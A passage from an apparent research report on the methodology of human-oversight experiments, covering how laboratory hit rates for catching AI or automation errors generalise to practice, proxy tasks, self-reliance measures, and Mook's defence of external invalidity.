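The same method works for other features that vary within the experiment. A researcher who has tested both clear and borderline errors can reweight the hit rates to match the mix of errors in practice. She must assume that experts in the laboratory respond as experts at work do, and that borderline errors are equally hard to spot in both settings.

### What reweighting cannot repair

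Reweighting needs at least some observations of every condition that occurs in practice. Suppose an alarm accompanies half of a system's failures at work and the other half are silent, but the experiment contained only failures with an alarm. Overseers caught 80% of them. At work, the overall hit rate would be:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × (hit rate for silent failures)

Nobody measured the second hit rate, so it could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the overall rate could be anything from 40% to 90%. Testing more people with the alarm would make the 80% estimate more precise but leave most of that range unchanged.

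Several of the most important features of oversight are missing from nearly all laboratory studies. Participants have not used the system for a year without seeing it fail, and they don't risk a disciplinary hearing if they stop it without good reason. Because no participants have a year's experience, researchers can't reweight the results to represent people who do.

A feature that takes only one value in the experiment causes the same difficulty. If the system fails 30% of the time for everyone, the data don't show what happens at 1%. A researcher can predict this with a model, such as the formula for an ideal overseer, but the prediction is only as good as the model. Radiologists' criterion shifted much less between the laboratory and the clinic than that formula predicts if each kind of mistake is as harmful in the clinic as in the laboratory. Testing two or three failure rates at least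 lets the researcher check whether people's behavior changes as the model assumes.

### Whether the measure is the one that matters

A study with the right participants and realistic failures can still measure the wrong thing. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined two common shortcuts. Their participants worked with an AI that judged the fat content of meals and explained its answers. In the proxy task, participants used the explanations to predict the AI's answer. In the actual decision task, they saw the AI's recommendation and gave their own answer.

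Results from the proxy task did not predict results from the actual decisions. People's ratings of how much they trusted and liked the system did not predict how well they performed with it either.

The proxy task could mislead because a participant can predict an AI's answers without recognizing which are wrong. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A participant who has worked out its rule can predict all 100 answers, including the 20 mistakes, and get a perfect score on the proxy task. If she also believes the rule is correct, she catches none of the mistakes when she has to decide for herself. Someone who knows more about food might predict the AI's answers badly but catch half of its mistakes.

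Nevertheless, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected ratings alongside objective measures. Ratings can help researchers find out why people did something, or whether they would be willing to use a system at all. But Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her.

Objective measures can also give conflicting results. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The overseer records her own answer to each before she sees the AI's, and she is right on 60. After seeing the AI's answers, she keeps 45 of her 60 right answers and switches to the AI's wrong answer on the other 15. On the remaining 40 questions, her answer already matches the AI's wrong answer, and she doesn't change it.

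In total, she lets 55 of the 100 errors through, so her hit rate is 45%. Nine of the reviewed studies use a newer measure, relative self-reliance, which counts only the cases where the person was right before seeing the wrong advice. On that measure she scores 45 out of 60, or 75%.

Both figures are correct. The 75% better measures how well she resists being talked out of a right answer. But all 55 errors affect applicants or patients, whether or not the AI caused them, so an organisation that wants to know how good a safeguard she is needs the 45%.

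The newer measure also requires people to answer before they see the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 studies, so researchers can't apply it where the advice is on the screen from the start.

### Experiments that show what can happen

Buçinca and colleagues' result comes from lay participants answering one kind of question. It shows that proxy tasks can mislead researchers, but it does not show how often they do. Showing that this can happen is enough for many purposes. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended this kind of evidence in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), arguing that critics often fault experiments for not representing a real setting that the researchers never meant to represent.

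One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, a bare wire one that supplied milk and a soft cloth one that did not. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. This was strong evidence against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them, because that theory predicted the opposite. The evidence was strong even though no wild monkey faces this choice and nobody would use the experiment to estimate how long wild monkeys cling to their mothers each day.

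Mook's defence covers some claims about oversight and not others:

| Claim | Does the defence cover it? |
|---|---|
| Professional pilots can overlook a problem because an aid doesn't mention it | Yes, because one good demonstration is enough |
| An overseer who looks at the evidence will always notice a wrong output | Yes, as a claim to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough |
| Physicians stop 83% of dangerous recommendations | No, because the figure depends on the cases and conditions |
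| A heatmap halves the share of wrong advice that radiologists follow | No, because it is a claim about size |
| Seven seconds is enough time for drivers to take over | No, because it has to hold for the drivers and hazards on real roads |

The defence also clarifies the dispute about automation in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues want a proper test of a theory, which requires the automation itself to fail, even if the failure is artificial. Jamieson and Skraaning want to know whether the theory is a good guide for control room designers, so they need realistic crews doing realistic work. The 18 earlier studies are good evidence that more automation can make failures worse. A designer choosing between two systems for a particular plant also needs to know how likely this is and how large the effect would be there.

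Mook's argument is easy to misuse when an experiment has a reassuring result. An experiment in which overseers catch most errors shows that people can catch them, perhaps when they are fresh, expect errors and have plenty of time. A company that wants to rely on human oversight needs to know whether its staff will catch errors when they are tired and the system has been right nearly every time for months. For that purpose, evidence that overseers can miss errors is much more useful than evidence that they can catch them.

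A bad result in the laboratory can support a stronger conclusion if the conditions there were easier than at work. If overseers miss half of the errors when errors are frequent and they have nothing else to do, they will probably miss at least half when errors are rare and other tasks interrupt them. The laboratory hit rate is then a rough upper limit on the hit rate in practice.

But laboratories also make some things harder. Participants may have had ten minutes to learn an unfamiliar screen, and they usually can't ask a colleague or look at the file again tomorrow. In the simulated intensive care unit, unlimited time probably made errors easier to catch, while the lack of a senior colleague to consult probably made them harder to catch. When the differences have opposite effects, the laboratory figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit, and researchers would have to measure each effect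 to know whether the figure is too high or too low.
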